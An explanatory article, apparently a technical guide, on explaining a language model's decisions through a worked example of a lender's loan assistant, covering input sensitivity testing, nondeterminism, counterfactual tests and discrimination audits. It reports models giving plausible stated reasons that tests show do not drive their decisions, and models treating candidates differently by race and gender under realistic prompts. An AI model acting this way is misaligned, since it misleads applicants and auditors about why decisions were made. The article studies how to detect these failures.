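# Explaining a language model's decisions in enterprise use: input sensitivity testing, hallucination detection and activation analysis

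## What the three methods examine, and what access to a model allows

A large language model is a program that developers train on a great deal of writing to continue text by predicting what comes next. Companies use these models to sort insurance claims, answer customers, summarise contracts and screen applications. When an output affects somebody, that person, an auditor or a supervisor may ask why the model produced it, and in some cases the law requires the company to answer. The question is hard because nobody wrote the rules that the model follows. Training adjusted billions of numbers, called weights, and they contain no written rule such as "refer applicants with a gap in employment".

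Engineers and researchers have three kinds of method for explaining a language model's decisions. They change the input and watch the output, check answers for statements that are false or unsupported by the source documents, and analyse the numbers the model computes as it processes a text.

A hypothetical lender's loan officers use a language model as an assistant. For each application, the assistant receives a file with six parts: an income statement, an employment record, a credit report, a letter from the applicant and two excerpts from the lender's policy. It answers APPROVE or REFER (which sends the file to a loan officer) and gives its reason in a sentence. In one file, both the employment record and the letter mention a 14-month gap in employment. The assistant answers REFER, "because of the gap in employment", and the applicant wants to know whether that was the real reason.

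### From the prompt to the answer

The software first cuts the prompt, here the lender's instructions and the six documents, into tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. It replaces each token with a list of numbers, called an embedding, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention moves information between positions. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this as the step in which each token weights and gathers information from other tokens in the sequence. The numbers at the end of the file can therefore carry information from a policy excerpt several pages earlier. A small network called the multilayer perceptron then transforms the numbers at each position separately. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025), a study of language models in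 finance by two Barclays analysts, describes the same sequence from tokens through embeddings, attention and perceptron to the final scores.

A model's activations, or hidden states, are the numbers it computes at each layer for each token. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer computes about 393 million activations for a file of 3,000 tokens before it produces the first word of its answer. Nobody can read an explanation directly from these numbers.

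From the last layer the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose only two tokens have a real chance of being chosen, REFER with a logit of 4.0 and APPROVE with 2.6. The formula gives them probabilities of about 0.80 and 0.20. Programming interfaces usually report the natural logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities, which here are −0.22 and −1.62. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities.

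The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, the same file can get REFER on one run and APPROVE on another. The assistant writes REFER before it writes its reason, so the written reason cannot have influenced the label. Many current models write a passage of reasoning before they answer, so the label depends on that passage as well as on the file.

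### Three kinds of method

Input sensitivity testing examines what the output depended on. A tester makes a perturbation, a deliberate change to the input such as deleting the applicant's letter, then runs the model again and compares the outputs. The tester changes an input part, which may be a word, a sentence, a passage or a whole document. If the tester changes one fact and keeps the rest, say by turning the 14-month gap into a 2-month gap wherever it appears, the altered file is a counterfactual input. Some procedures also give every input part an attribution, a score for how much the output depended on it. Tatsat and Shater class perturbation tests as behavioural methods, which treat the model as a black box, and note that such methods give limited insight into its internal structure.

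Hallucination detection checks whether a user can rely on the output. Yang and colleagues describe hallucination as a model stating incorrect "facts" with high confidence. A company that supplies its own documents needs a broader definition, in which a hallucination is a statement that is false or that the supplied sources do not support. Groundedness refers only to whether those sources support a statement, not whether it is true. If the assistant wrote that the applicant lost her job when a factory closed, and no document mentioned a factory, the statement would be ungrounded even if it were true. Detection methods compare statements with the documents, or compare several answers to the same question with each other. The loan officer can use these methods to decide whether to distrust an answer, but not to find out how the model produced it.

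Activation analysis examines what the model represented or computed on the way to the output. Tatsat and Shater divide the techniques into observation and intervention. Through observation, an analyst might find that the activations at some layer carry information about the employment gap. That alone does not show that the model used the information. To test whether it did, the analyst intervenes by changing those activations and checking whether the output changes from REFER to APPROVE.

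### Predicting an error, showing dependence, showing a mechanism

These methods produce three classes of result, which do not match the methods one to one. Much confusion in practice comes from mistaking one class of result for another.

Predicting an error means producing a score that tends to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones. The score doesn't have to reflect the cause. If the assistant makes more mistakes on long files, page count predicts errors, and a lender could reasonably send long files to a human. But the lender could not tell an applicant that her file was referred because of its page count.

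Showing dependence means showing that the output changes when an input part changes. With $x$ for the original file and $x'$ for the counterfactual file with the shorter gap, one measure of the effect is

$$\Delta = P(\text{REFER} \mid x) - P(\text{REFER} \mid x')$$

If the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.30, the effect is 0.50. The noise floor is the amount the output varies when the same file is submitted again unchanged. If the effect exceeds the noise floor, the lender has shown that the length of the gap causally affected the answer for this file. A small effect is harder to interpret. Deleting only the employment record may leave the answer at REFER because the letter still mentions the gap, and a tester who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the gap did not matter.

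Showing a mechanism means identifying the computation inside the model through which the gap raised the score of REFER, then changing that computation and confirming that the output changes. Input tests cannot do this on their own, because different computations can produce the same outputs. For example, one program can multiply by looking up a table and another by repeated addition, and no test of their products will tell them apart. Yet *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, found that many published evaluations rest on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. If that were true, a full account of what the outputs depend on would also be enough to identify the mechanism.

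Deeper access to a model does not by itself give a stronger result. A probe, for example, is a small classifier that an analyst trains on the model's activations to predict a property, such as whether an answer is wrong. Such a probe requires access to the model's internals, but it still only predicts errors, as the page count does.

### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how closely it reflects the process that produced the output, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. People often confuse the two, but an explanation can have either without the other. They give the example of a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind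 in this case, because the judge's mistake has legal consequences.

It is easy to make the same mistake with the lender's assistant. A loan officer will find "because of the gap in employment" a sensible reason, since loan officers refer files for that reason themselves. The model was trained on text in which people give such reasons, so it could well produce the sentence whether or not the gap affected the label. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss a similar arrangement, in which developers train a separate text generator on human-written explanations and use it to explain another model's outputs. They argue that plausibility dominates in that arrangement and that nothing guarantees faithfulness. In the lender's case, the same network writes both the label and the reason, so the two could be connected, but the lender would have to test for this.

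Asking loan officers to rate the explanations doesn't test whether the explanations are faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. They also reject scoring an explanation against the answer that people consider correct, because that answer is only what the model should have given, and a wrong output needs a faithful explanation as much as a right one does.

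Explanations that improve people's decisions are not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that supposedly highlights the important words of an input. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users come to trust the outputs with sensible-looking highlights, and their performance improves because the highlights signal errors, but the highlights don't show which words the output depended on. The same objection would apply to a vendor's trial in which staff made fewer mistakes with explanations switched on.

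Any explanation simplifies, so for some inputs it will differ from what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs. That standard is more useful to a lender, which needs to know how faithful the assistant's reasons are on loan files and can assess its customer emails separately.

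### What each level of access permits

How much of this a company can do depends on what it can get out of the model.

| Access | What the company obtains | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Text in, text out | Perturb the input; compare repeated answers; check statements against documents |
| Grey-box | Token probabilities as well | Measure small shifts in an answer; find the words where the model was least certain |
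| White-box | Weights and activations as well | Train probes; take activations apart; alter them and watch the output |

Black-box access is enough to predict errors and show dependence, but it becomes laborious when effects are small. Suppose deleting the letter lowers the probability of REFER from 0.80 to 0.70. If the lender can see token probabilities and the model answers without writing out its reasoning first, one run of each version shows the shift. If the lender can see only the text, it has to run each version many times and count how often the answer is REFER. After 100 runs, its estimate of a true 80% share still has a standard error of 4 percentage points ($\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 100}$).

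However, token probabilities show only how close APPROVE came to REFER, not what put REFER ahead. They are easy to oversell. When Google introduced them for its Gemini models on its Vertex AI cloud service, Dong (2025) wrote in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that "The model's reasoning is no longer a black box." If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the label's probability describes only the last step, given that reasoning. Another run might produce different reasoning and a different probability.

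An analyst needs white-box access to show a mechanism, because doing so requires changing something inside the model. In practice, this limits the analyst to models whose developers publish the weights. Although Tatsat and Shater were concerned with a large bank's problems, they ran their experiments on two open models, GPT-2 and Gemma.

### What commercial providers return in late 2026

Most companies rent their models through an application programming interface (API), which their software uses to send prompts and receive answers. The provider decides what the API returns, and few of the largest providers still offer grey-box access.

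OpenAI still offers token probabilities on some models. The reference page for its main interface, *Create a model response*, lists log-probabilities of the output text among the extra data a caller may request. However, *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's current guide to its newest models, requires developers to remove that request unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the range, do not. A lender could therefore obtain probabilities from Terra with reasoning off, but they would not apply to answers its assistant produces with reasoning on.

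Even documented options need to be tested. In January 2026 a developer reported on OpenAI's forum, under the title *GPT-5.1/5.2*, that the list of log-probabilities came back empty when he required the model to answer in a fixed data format. He had wanted to use them as a confidence signal for classification labels. An assistant restricted to APPROVE or REFER would typically use such a format.

Anthropic's Claude models do not return log-probabilities through the interface that Anthropic provides for software written for OpenAI's. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, that interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves the field empty. The page points developers to Anthropic's own interface for several other missing functions, but offers no such alternative for this one. It also says that recent Claude models reject any temperature below 1, which limits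 black-box testing. Testers therefore cannot switch off the randomness in a model's choice of tokens by lowering the temperature, and have to measure it instead.

Google's position has shifted since its 2025 announcement. Users in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that requests that had worked until that day were failing with an error message. In a later thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt was told that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities. A forum reply is weaker evidence than documentation, but it fits what the users saw. J_Kvt could still get log-probabilities from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a thread title on Google's cloud forum refers to that model's retirement on 20 October 2026. It is unclear whether Gemini 4 models return them. Google Cloud's *Gemini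 Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announce the general release of three Gemini 4 models, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, in November 2026, but the announcements do not mention token probabilities among the capabilities.

A company that builds its controls on token probabilities should therefore expect to lose access to them. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer reports that his team used log-probabilities to judge confidence in answers drawn from retrieved documents and had to stop when it moved to a newer model.

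OpenAI's list of extra outputs and Anthropic's response fields do not include activations, and Google's announcements of the Gemini 4 models do not mention them. OpenAI's list does include the model's reasoning tokens in encrypted form, but these are text, which the caller can send back in a later request but cannot read.

A company that wants more access can run an open model on its own machines, but what it can see still depends on the software. According to an answer in the Hugging Face forum thread *Add scores output from TGI*, Text Generation Inference, a widely used program for serving open models, returns log-probabilities for output tokens on request, and for prompt tokens if the operator starts the program with the right option. It does not normally return the full set of logits, so the company has only grey-box access through this program even though it holds the model's weights.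 To read or alter activations, its engineers have to run the model in code that exposes the layers.

A company that relies on a closed model can still use activation analysis indirectly, by giving an open model the loan file and the closed model's answer as text and analysing the open model's activations. The activations of this "observer model" may help to predict whether the answer is wrong, since any unsupported claim is in the text it processes, but how well this works needs to be tested by experiment. The observer also has its own weights, may split the text into different tokens, and receives none of the hidden reasoning that may have preceded the answer. If an analyst alters the observer's activations and the observer's output changes from REFER to APPROVE, the result reveals something about a mechanism in the observer, but it is not direct evidence of how the closed model arrived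 at REFER.

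## Measuring how much an answer changes by chance and by wording

A sensitivity test starts by measuring the noise floor, which is how much the answer varies when the input stays the same. Suppose the lender's tester submits the applicant's unchanged file 100 times, each time in a new session with the same model version, instructions and settings. The assistant answers REFER 82 times and APPROVE 18 times. She has to compare every later result with this variation.

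### What a single run conceals

The 82% is an estimate of how often the assistant would refer this file if the tester could run it forever. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{100}} \approx 0.038$$

and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% interval from 74.5% to 89.5%. The Wilson interval, which works better when a share is close to 0 or 1, runs from 73% to 88%.

A single run would most likely have returned REFER, and the lender would have taken that for a settled decision. Even with five runs, the probability that all of them return REFER is $0.82^5$, or 37%.

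Single runs are more misleading when the tester compares two versions of a file. Suppose she runs the original once, deletes a document that has no influence on the answer, and runs the file again. The two answers will differ with probability $2 \times 0.82 \times 0.18$, or about 30%, and she may conclude that the document mattered.

The noise floor depends on how she counts disagreement. If she compares each run with the majority answer, 18% of runs differ, but if she compares runs in pairs, 30% of pairs differ. She needs to use the same method for the runs on the changed file.

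### Why answers vary even at temperature zero

Much of this variation comes from the random choice of tokens, which the temperature setting controls. The software divides the logits by the temperature before it applies the softmax function, so a lower temperature favours more likely tokens. In the earlier example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of REFER from 0.80 to 0.94. At temperature zero the software takes the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should produce the same text every time, but in practice it often doesn't.

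*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces the problem to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a computer kept three significant digits, 1230 + 4 would round to 1230, and adding another 4 would again give 1230. Adding the two 4s first would give 8, and 1230 + 8 would round to 1240.

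The order of additions changes because a server processes several customers' requests together, in a batch whose size depends on traffic. Engineers often blamed the many cores of a graphics processor, which may finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is not the cause, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives results that are identical to the last bit. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of batch size with a sum of four numbers. When the batch holds one request, the software splits the sum between two processing units and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. When it holds four requests, each unit takes whole requests and adds $a+b+c+d$ from left to right. *DiFR* (2025) adds that in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks, the choice of sub-network can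 also depend on the other requests in the batch.

Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on the open model Qwen3-235B. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

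A rounding difference changes a token only when two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores. At temperature zero, rounding would change very few files' labels if the lender's assistant wrote only a label, but if it reasons for a thousand tokens first, near-ties are more likely, and one early change can lead to a different argument and a different label.

### Making runs repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab also published replacement routines that fix this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these, all 1,000 texts were identical, but a workload on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. Developers of the main programs for serving open models then took up the idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the deterministic mode of one such program, SGLang. In one test, 50 trials produced 18 different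 outputs in normal mode and only one in deterministic mode. The average slowdown was 34%, and LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. Another program, vLLM, has a similar feature, which its *Batch Invariance* documentation still labels a beta.

These modes have stayed out of ordinary service because they slow servers down. Zhao and colleagues found that they cut the number of tokens a server delivers by up to 74%, and *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for deterministic output slowed a whole batch by 56%. *CoRun* avoids much of the loss by padding every batch to the same size during generation, which made it 15% to 324% faster than the replacement routines. It guarantees identical output only on the same hardware, software and number format, so an auditor who reruns a decision on newer machines may still get different text.

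Companies that rent a closed model cannot switch on such a mode themselves. OpenAI has offered a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, but promises only that outputs will "mostly be identical". Microsoft warns that answers may vary even when the seed and the provider's configuration code both match. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature. OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, states in its *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, so a tester who requests zero through OpenRouter may not notice that the answers are still sampled randomly.

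Repeatable output helps reproduce a decision, but it can hide the noise floor. With a fixed seed on a deterministic server, the model would give the same answer for the loan file in all 100 runs, either REFER or APPROVE depending on the seed. The tester would have to vary the seed to see the 82/18 split. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference for similar reasons, though a company can reasonably want deterministic inference for records and stochastic inference for tests.

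### Designing a wording test

Once the tester has the noise floor, she can measure how much the answer depends on wording that shouldn't matter. She might paraphrase the lender's instructions, change the heading layout, move the applicant's letter to the end of the file, or ask for "REFER or APPROVE" instead of "APPROVE or REFER".

Each change has to preserve the meaning, which is easy to get wrong. For example, if staff "should" refer applicants with a gap of more than 12 months, a paraphrase that they "may" do so changes the policy. Moving a paragraph that begins "the following exceptions" can also separate it from those exceptions. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) sensibly had two judges check each rewrite and discarded it if either judge objected on any criterion. The researchers did not repair rejected rewrites or use the tested models' answers to decide which rewrites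 to keep.

The test also needs a change that should affect the answer, because otherwise finding no effect may only mean that the test can't detect one. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) included such a change in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, a study of 50 medical dilemmas with two defensible recommendations each. They ran three versions of each case ten times each: the original, one that paraphrased the phrases carrying ethical weight, and one that reversed those phrases, so that a patient who wanted one treatment now wanted the other. These reversals are changes of fact, which the next section covers.

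The tester then chooses an outcome measure. The simplest is the flip rate, the share of decisions that change. *Framing Matters* (2026) pairs it with a measure of how far the probabilities of the labels move:

$$L_1 = \sum_{y} |p_{\text{base}}(y) - p_{\text{changed}}(y)|$$

If moving the letter lowers REFER from 82% to 61%, a tester who records only majority flips will miss the change, because REFER is still the majority answer. But $L_1$ is 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.42, and *Framing Matters* counts 0.3 or more as a high shift.

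An average can also stay nearly the same while individual decisions change. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) added narrative to cases that models had to approve or deny, and 194 of 6,734 paired decisions (2.9%) changed. Of these, 106 went from approval to denial and 88 went the other way, so the overall approval rate moved by less than 0.3 percentage points. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, so some of these decisions would have changed without any narrative. Models that change similar shares of their answers can lose different amounts of accuracy. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), two small models each changed about 19.5% of their answers under the same perturbation, but one lost 6 points of accuracy and the other lost 8.

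When the output is free text, such as the assistant's reason, the tester has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Many teams give this job to another language model, whose verdicts also vary. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two small OpenAI models two equivalent sets of judging instructions, and the majority verdicts under the two sets agreed on only 8 of 10 questions for one model and 7 of 10 for the other. Ten questions are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the disagreement is reason enough to check a judge against people before relying on it. Chandak and colleagues checked the model that extracted the recommendation from each answer, and it matched a human reviewer on all 50 sampled responses.

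The tester should fix the number of runs in advance so that she can't stop when the result suits her. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 82% to 62%, she needs about 75 runs of each version. A fall to 72% takes about 275, and a fall to 77% about 1,000. She should also run the two versions in random order over the same period. If she ran the original on Monday and the paraphrase on Friday, a change the provider made in between would look like an effect of wording.

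Suppose she runs four variants of the loan file 100 times each:

| Version of the file | REFER in 100 runs | Change from 82 | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions paraphrased | 79 | −3 | −14 to +8 |
| Headings in capitals | 85 | +3 | −7 to +13 |
| Labels in reverse order | 74 | −8 | −19 to +3 |
| Letter moved to the end | 61 | −21 | −33 to −9 |

Only the last interval excludes zero. The reversed labels may have a real effect that 100 runs are too few to distinguish from chance. The tester should also correct for making four comparisons, since four independent tests of harmless changes would produce at least one false alarm about 19% of the time. Dividing the 5% error rate by four widens the last interval to between −37 and −5 points, which still excludes zero.

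### How sensitive models are to wording

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts that contained a few worked examples. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews this research, cites a later study of 20 models in which paraphrases changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

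*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of this sensitivity to prompt wording came from how answers were scored. Many studies compared the probabilities a model gave to the answer options, or searched its text for an answer in a fixed format, and so marked correct answers wrong when they were phrased unexpectedly. Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and had a language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. With this scoring, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates on one science benchmark fell from 0.28 to 0.005.

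Their data show why a steady average is not enough for the lender. When people checked the answers to a sample of questions, the verdict was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of questions, and for only 52% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The average stayed steady because gains on some questions offset losses on others, but that does not help an applicant if the decision on her file changes with the wording. However, the check used one answer per template, so some of the disagreement may be run-to-run variation.

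Chandak and colleagues avoided that problem by measuring the noise floor. With Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 3% of unchanged reruns deviated from the majority answer. The rate stayed below 9% for paraphrases, even those that replaced nearly every word of a phrase, and a statistical test did not distinguish them from the reruns. Reversing the phrases raised the rate sharply. In October 2026, *When Protection Overrides Consequences* reported a similar result for 262 questions about which of two things to attend to first, such as a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain. Paraphrasing produced no reliable shift in any of four models, although the paper notes that other rewordings might.

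Smaller and specialised models vary more. *PSF-Med* (2026) tested nine models that answer questions about medical images and found an elevenfold difference between them in how often paraphrasing a question flipped the answer. The general-purpose models in the test, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, also changed their answers. The public-health study found that the flip rate of one small model, Mistral-7B, ranged from 15% to 38% depending on the task.

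The best current models therefore seem fairly insensitive to careful paraphrase on average, but the lender can't assume this for a borderline file. Suppose a new wording lowers the logit of REFER by 0.5 relative to APPROVE. If the assistant refers a file 97% of the time, the rate drops to 95%, a change few tests would detect, while the rate for the applicant's file drops from 82% to 73%.

### What an unstable answer shows about a decision

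The 82/18 split shows that chance played a part in this applicant's result. All 100 runs contained the same 14-month employment gap, so the gap cannot explain why some runs ended in REFER and others in APPROVE. It may well explain why the assistant refers the file 82% of the time rather than 30%, but the tester has to change the gap to find out. The assistant's stated reason, "because of the gap in employment", is incomplete at best.

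The effect of moving the letter shows that the answer also depends on the order of the documents, which no loan officer would accept as a ground for referral. The test does not show why this happens. The model might give more weight to whatever comes last, or the letter might separate two documents that the model otherwise connects.

Neither stability nor instability shows which answer is right. Chandak and colleagues put their dilemmas to 25 physicians, who often split sharply, while most of the 12 models they tested gave the same recommendation nearly every time. How much a model's answers varied on a case had almost no relation to how much the physicians disagreed. A lender that sends only unstable files to a loan officer would therefore miss files on which its own officers disagree.

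The lender could also run each file five times and use the majority answer. For the applicant's file, this would raise the chance of REFER from 82% to about 96%. The assistant would look more consistent, but its judgement of the file would be no better.

### Cost, and when to test a sample of files

Repeating the test on one file costs little. OpenAI's changelog lists GPT-6.1 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. With 3,000 tokens in the file and 500 in the answer, a run costs 1.1 cents and the 100 baseline runs cost $1.10. Running each of the four variants 100 times brings the total to $5.50. If the model also writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning per run, billed as output, the total is about $30. Checking that the paraphrases preserve the meaning will probably cost more in staff time. A cheaper model can't be used for the test, because its noise floor isn't a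 measure of how much the answers vary in the model that made the decision.

A test on one file can support a statement about only one decision. The lender needs a sample of files if it wants to claim that its assistant is insensitive to wording, or if it is about to rewrite the assistant's instructions or change its model. When Chandak and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-5.6 Sol in place of GPT-5.2, the majority recommendation changed on 6 of 50 cases, which a test on one file could easily have missed.

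For an average over many files, it is better to add files than runs. With $m$ files and $r$ runs of each, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{between}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{within}}^2}{m\,r}$$

where the first term reflects differences between files and the second the variation between runs of the same file. A budget of 2,000 runs could cover 20 files 100 times or 200 files 10 times. The second term is the same in both plans, but the first is ten times smaller with 200 files. The tester must not treat the 2,000 answers as independent, since runs of one file resemble each other, and she should calculate her intervals from the differences between files.

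She should also decide beforehand what counts as passing, and apply that rule to the unfavourable end of the interval. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) tested whether small models were reliable enough for routine steps in automated work, using four phrasings in each of 28 configurations. With the most favourable phrasing, three results crossed the pass mark, but none did when the lower end of the interval had to cross it. Even if rewording changes the majority answer on none of 200 randomly chosen files, the true rate of such changes could still be as high as about 1.5%.

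Ten runs are too few to judge an individual file, because a file with a true REFER rate of 82% would still return REFER all ten times in about 14% of cases. The tester can run every sampled file ten times, then do 100 runs on each file whose answers differed.

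## Changing one fact at a time, and testing the model's stated reasons

A counterfactual input changes one fact in the applicant's file, whereas the wording tests kept all the facts the same. Testing with these inputs shows which facts the answer depends on and whether the assistant's stated reason is one of them.

She decides to test the employment gap, the applicant's debt-to-income ratio (the share of monthly income that goes on debt payments) and the applicant's name. She includes the ratio because the assistant gave it as the reason in 32 of the 82 baseline runs that ended in REFER. It gave the gap in the other 50. The applicant's ratio is 46%, and the lender's policy limit is 43%. She includes the name because it should not affect the decision.

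### Making the changed file

She first writes down the fact and its two possible values, in this case either a 14-month gap between two jobs or no gap. Then she looks for every place where the fact appears or can be worked out. The gap is in the employment record and the letter. The ratio may not be stated anywhere, but the assistant can calculate it from the income statement and the credit report. A name also appears in signatures and email addresses.

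Removing the gap is hard because something has to fill the 14 months. If she extends the earlier job, the applicant gains 14 months of experience. If she moves that job forward, the experience stays the same but the career starts later. Both edits change something besides the gap, so she should try each and see whether the results agree. She also has to delete the letter's sentence about the gap and any explanation it gave, such as caring for a parent. To lower the debt-to-income ratio to 40%, she cuts monthly debt payments from $2,300 to $2,000 on an income of $5,000 and corrects every total that includes them.

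Many researchers have a second language model write the edits, which saves time, but the edits need checking. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used a model to check whether edits changed more than intended, and this check removed 42% of the candidate factors. Some odd combinations still got through, such as an applicant with a Hispanic name and a Hindu affiliation. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) deleted facts from their medical cases rather than replacing them, because it is hard to say what a slightly different test result should imply.

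The tester also makes a placebo edit, a change of similar size that should not matter, such as a different street address for a former employer. She runs each version 100 times, as in the wording tests. If the placebo edit also changes the answer, the model may be reacting to any edit.

### What the loan file shows

| Version of the file | REFER in 100 runs | Change from 82 | 95% interval for the change |
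|---|---|---|---|
| Gap removed from both documents | 31 | −51 | −63 to −39 |
| Another applicant name | 79 | −3 | −14 to +8 |
| Debt-to-income ratio below the limit | 78 | −4 | −15 to +7 |

The gap had a large effect on the decision in this case. Without it, the assistant would have referred the applicant about 31% of the time instead of 82%. Something else in the file must account for the remaining referrals.

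The test does not support the ratio as a reason. If the ratio had decided the 32 runs that cited it, bringing it below the limit should have prevented many of those referrals, but REFER fell by only 4 points, which is within the noise. An applicant who received that reason and paid off some debt would probably have been referred again. The applicant in this case received the gap as the reason, which the test does support, but another run of the same file could have cited the ratio instead.

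The ratio could still matter, because if the gap is enough for a referral on its own, it may hide the ratio's effect. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) criticises tests that change a single fact because they miss facts that work in combination. The tester can check for this by lowering the ratio in the file that has no gap. If REFER then fell from 31 to 5, the ratio would be a second ground for referral, and the applicant would need to know about both.

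The interval runs from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 8, so the test can't exclude an effect that would be serious in a lending decision. Reporting that the name had no effect would therefore be a mistake. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 3 points would take about 1,340 runs of each version, which would cost about $29 at the price used earlier if the model does not reason first. The tester would still have compared only two names on one file. A lender that wants to know whether its assistant discriminates needs an audit over many files. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a study of mortgage decisions, used 15 Black and 15 White names in 1,500 pairs of prompts.

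### Discrimination audits in hiring

Economists developed the method to study human employers. They sent out fictitious job applications that were identical except for a name that signalled race, and counted the replies. Auditors of a language model do the same with prompts, changing one fact and comparing the model's answers.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, took 111 real IT résumés and changed only the name and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. When the prompts were simple, the models invited Black and White candidates, and men and women, to interview at nearly the same rates. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10%. With these details,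 interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black candidates and women. The gap for Mistral Small, an open model, grew from about 2 points to 11.

The gap also depended on how the models had to answer. With Meta's company description in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, but returned when the prompt also included an instruction to be highly selective. Removing names would not have been enough, because membership of a historically Black college's alumni network also produced a gap. Karvonen and Marks reduced these gaps by altering the models' activations.

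Those models are now old. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, compared 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026, each on 24,024 pairs of profiles for real job postings. Only the pairs in which the two candidates get different answers tell the auditor anything about a gap. If $b$ pairs favour the White candidate and $c$ favour the Black one, McNemar's test calculates

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

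and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For GPT-3.5, $b$ was 953 and $c$ was 443, which gives a value of about 186 and a gap of 2.1 points in favour of White names. Every later model showed either no clear gap or one in favour of Black names, of up to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

Gao and colleagues treat answers at temperature zero as deterministic, which the previous section showed is unsafe. But chance differences should affect both sides equally, so they would make the gap harder to detect, not create one.

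The same arithmetic tells a lender how large its own audit has to be. If a share $d$ of pairs get different answers and the lender wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap of $\delta$, it needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,d}{\delta^2}$$

pairs. With $d$ at 6%, close to the figure for GPT-3.5, a gap of 2 points takes about 1,200 files and a gap of 1 point about 4,700. An assistant whose answers vary more by chance needs more.

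### Audits of lending, and why results conflict

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, consumer credit and emergency triage. They combined 12 profiles in each field with 40 names and made 40,726 requests. The models rated applicants, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 points, with an interval from 0.5 points favoring one group to 0.2 points favoring the other.

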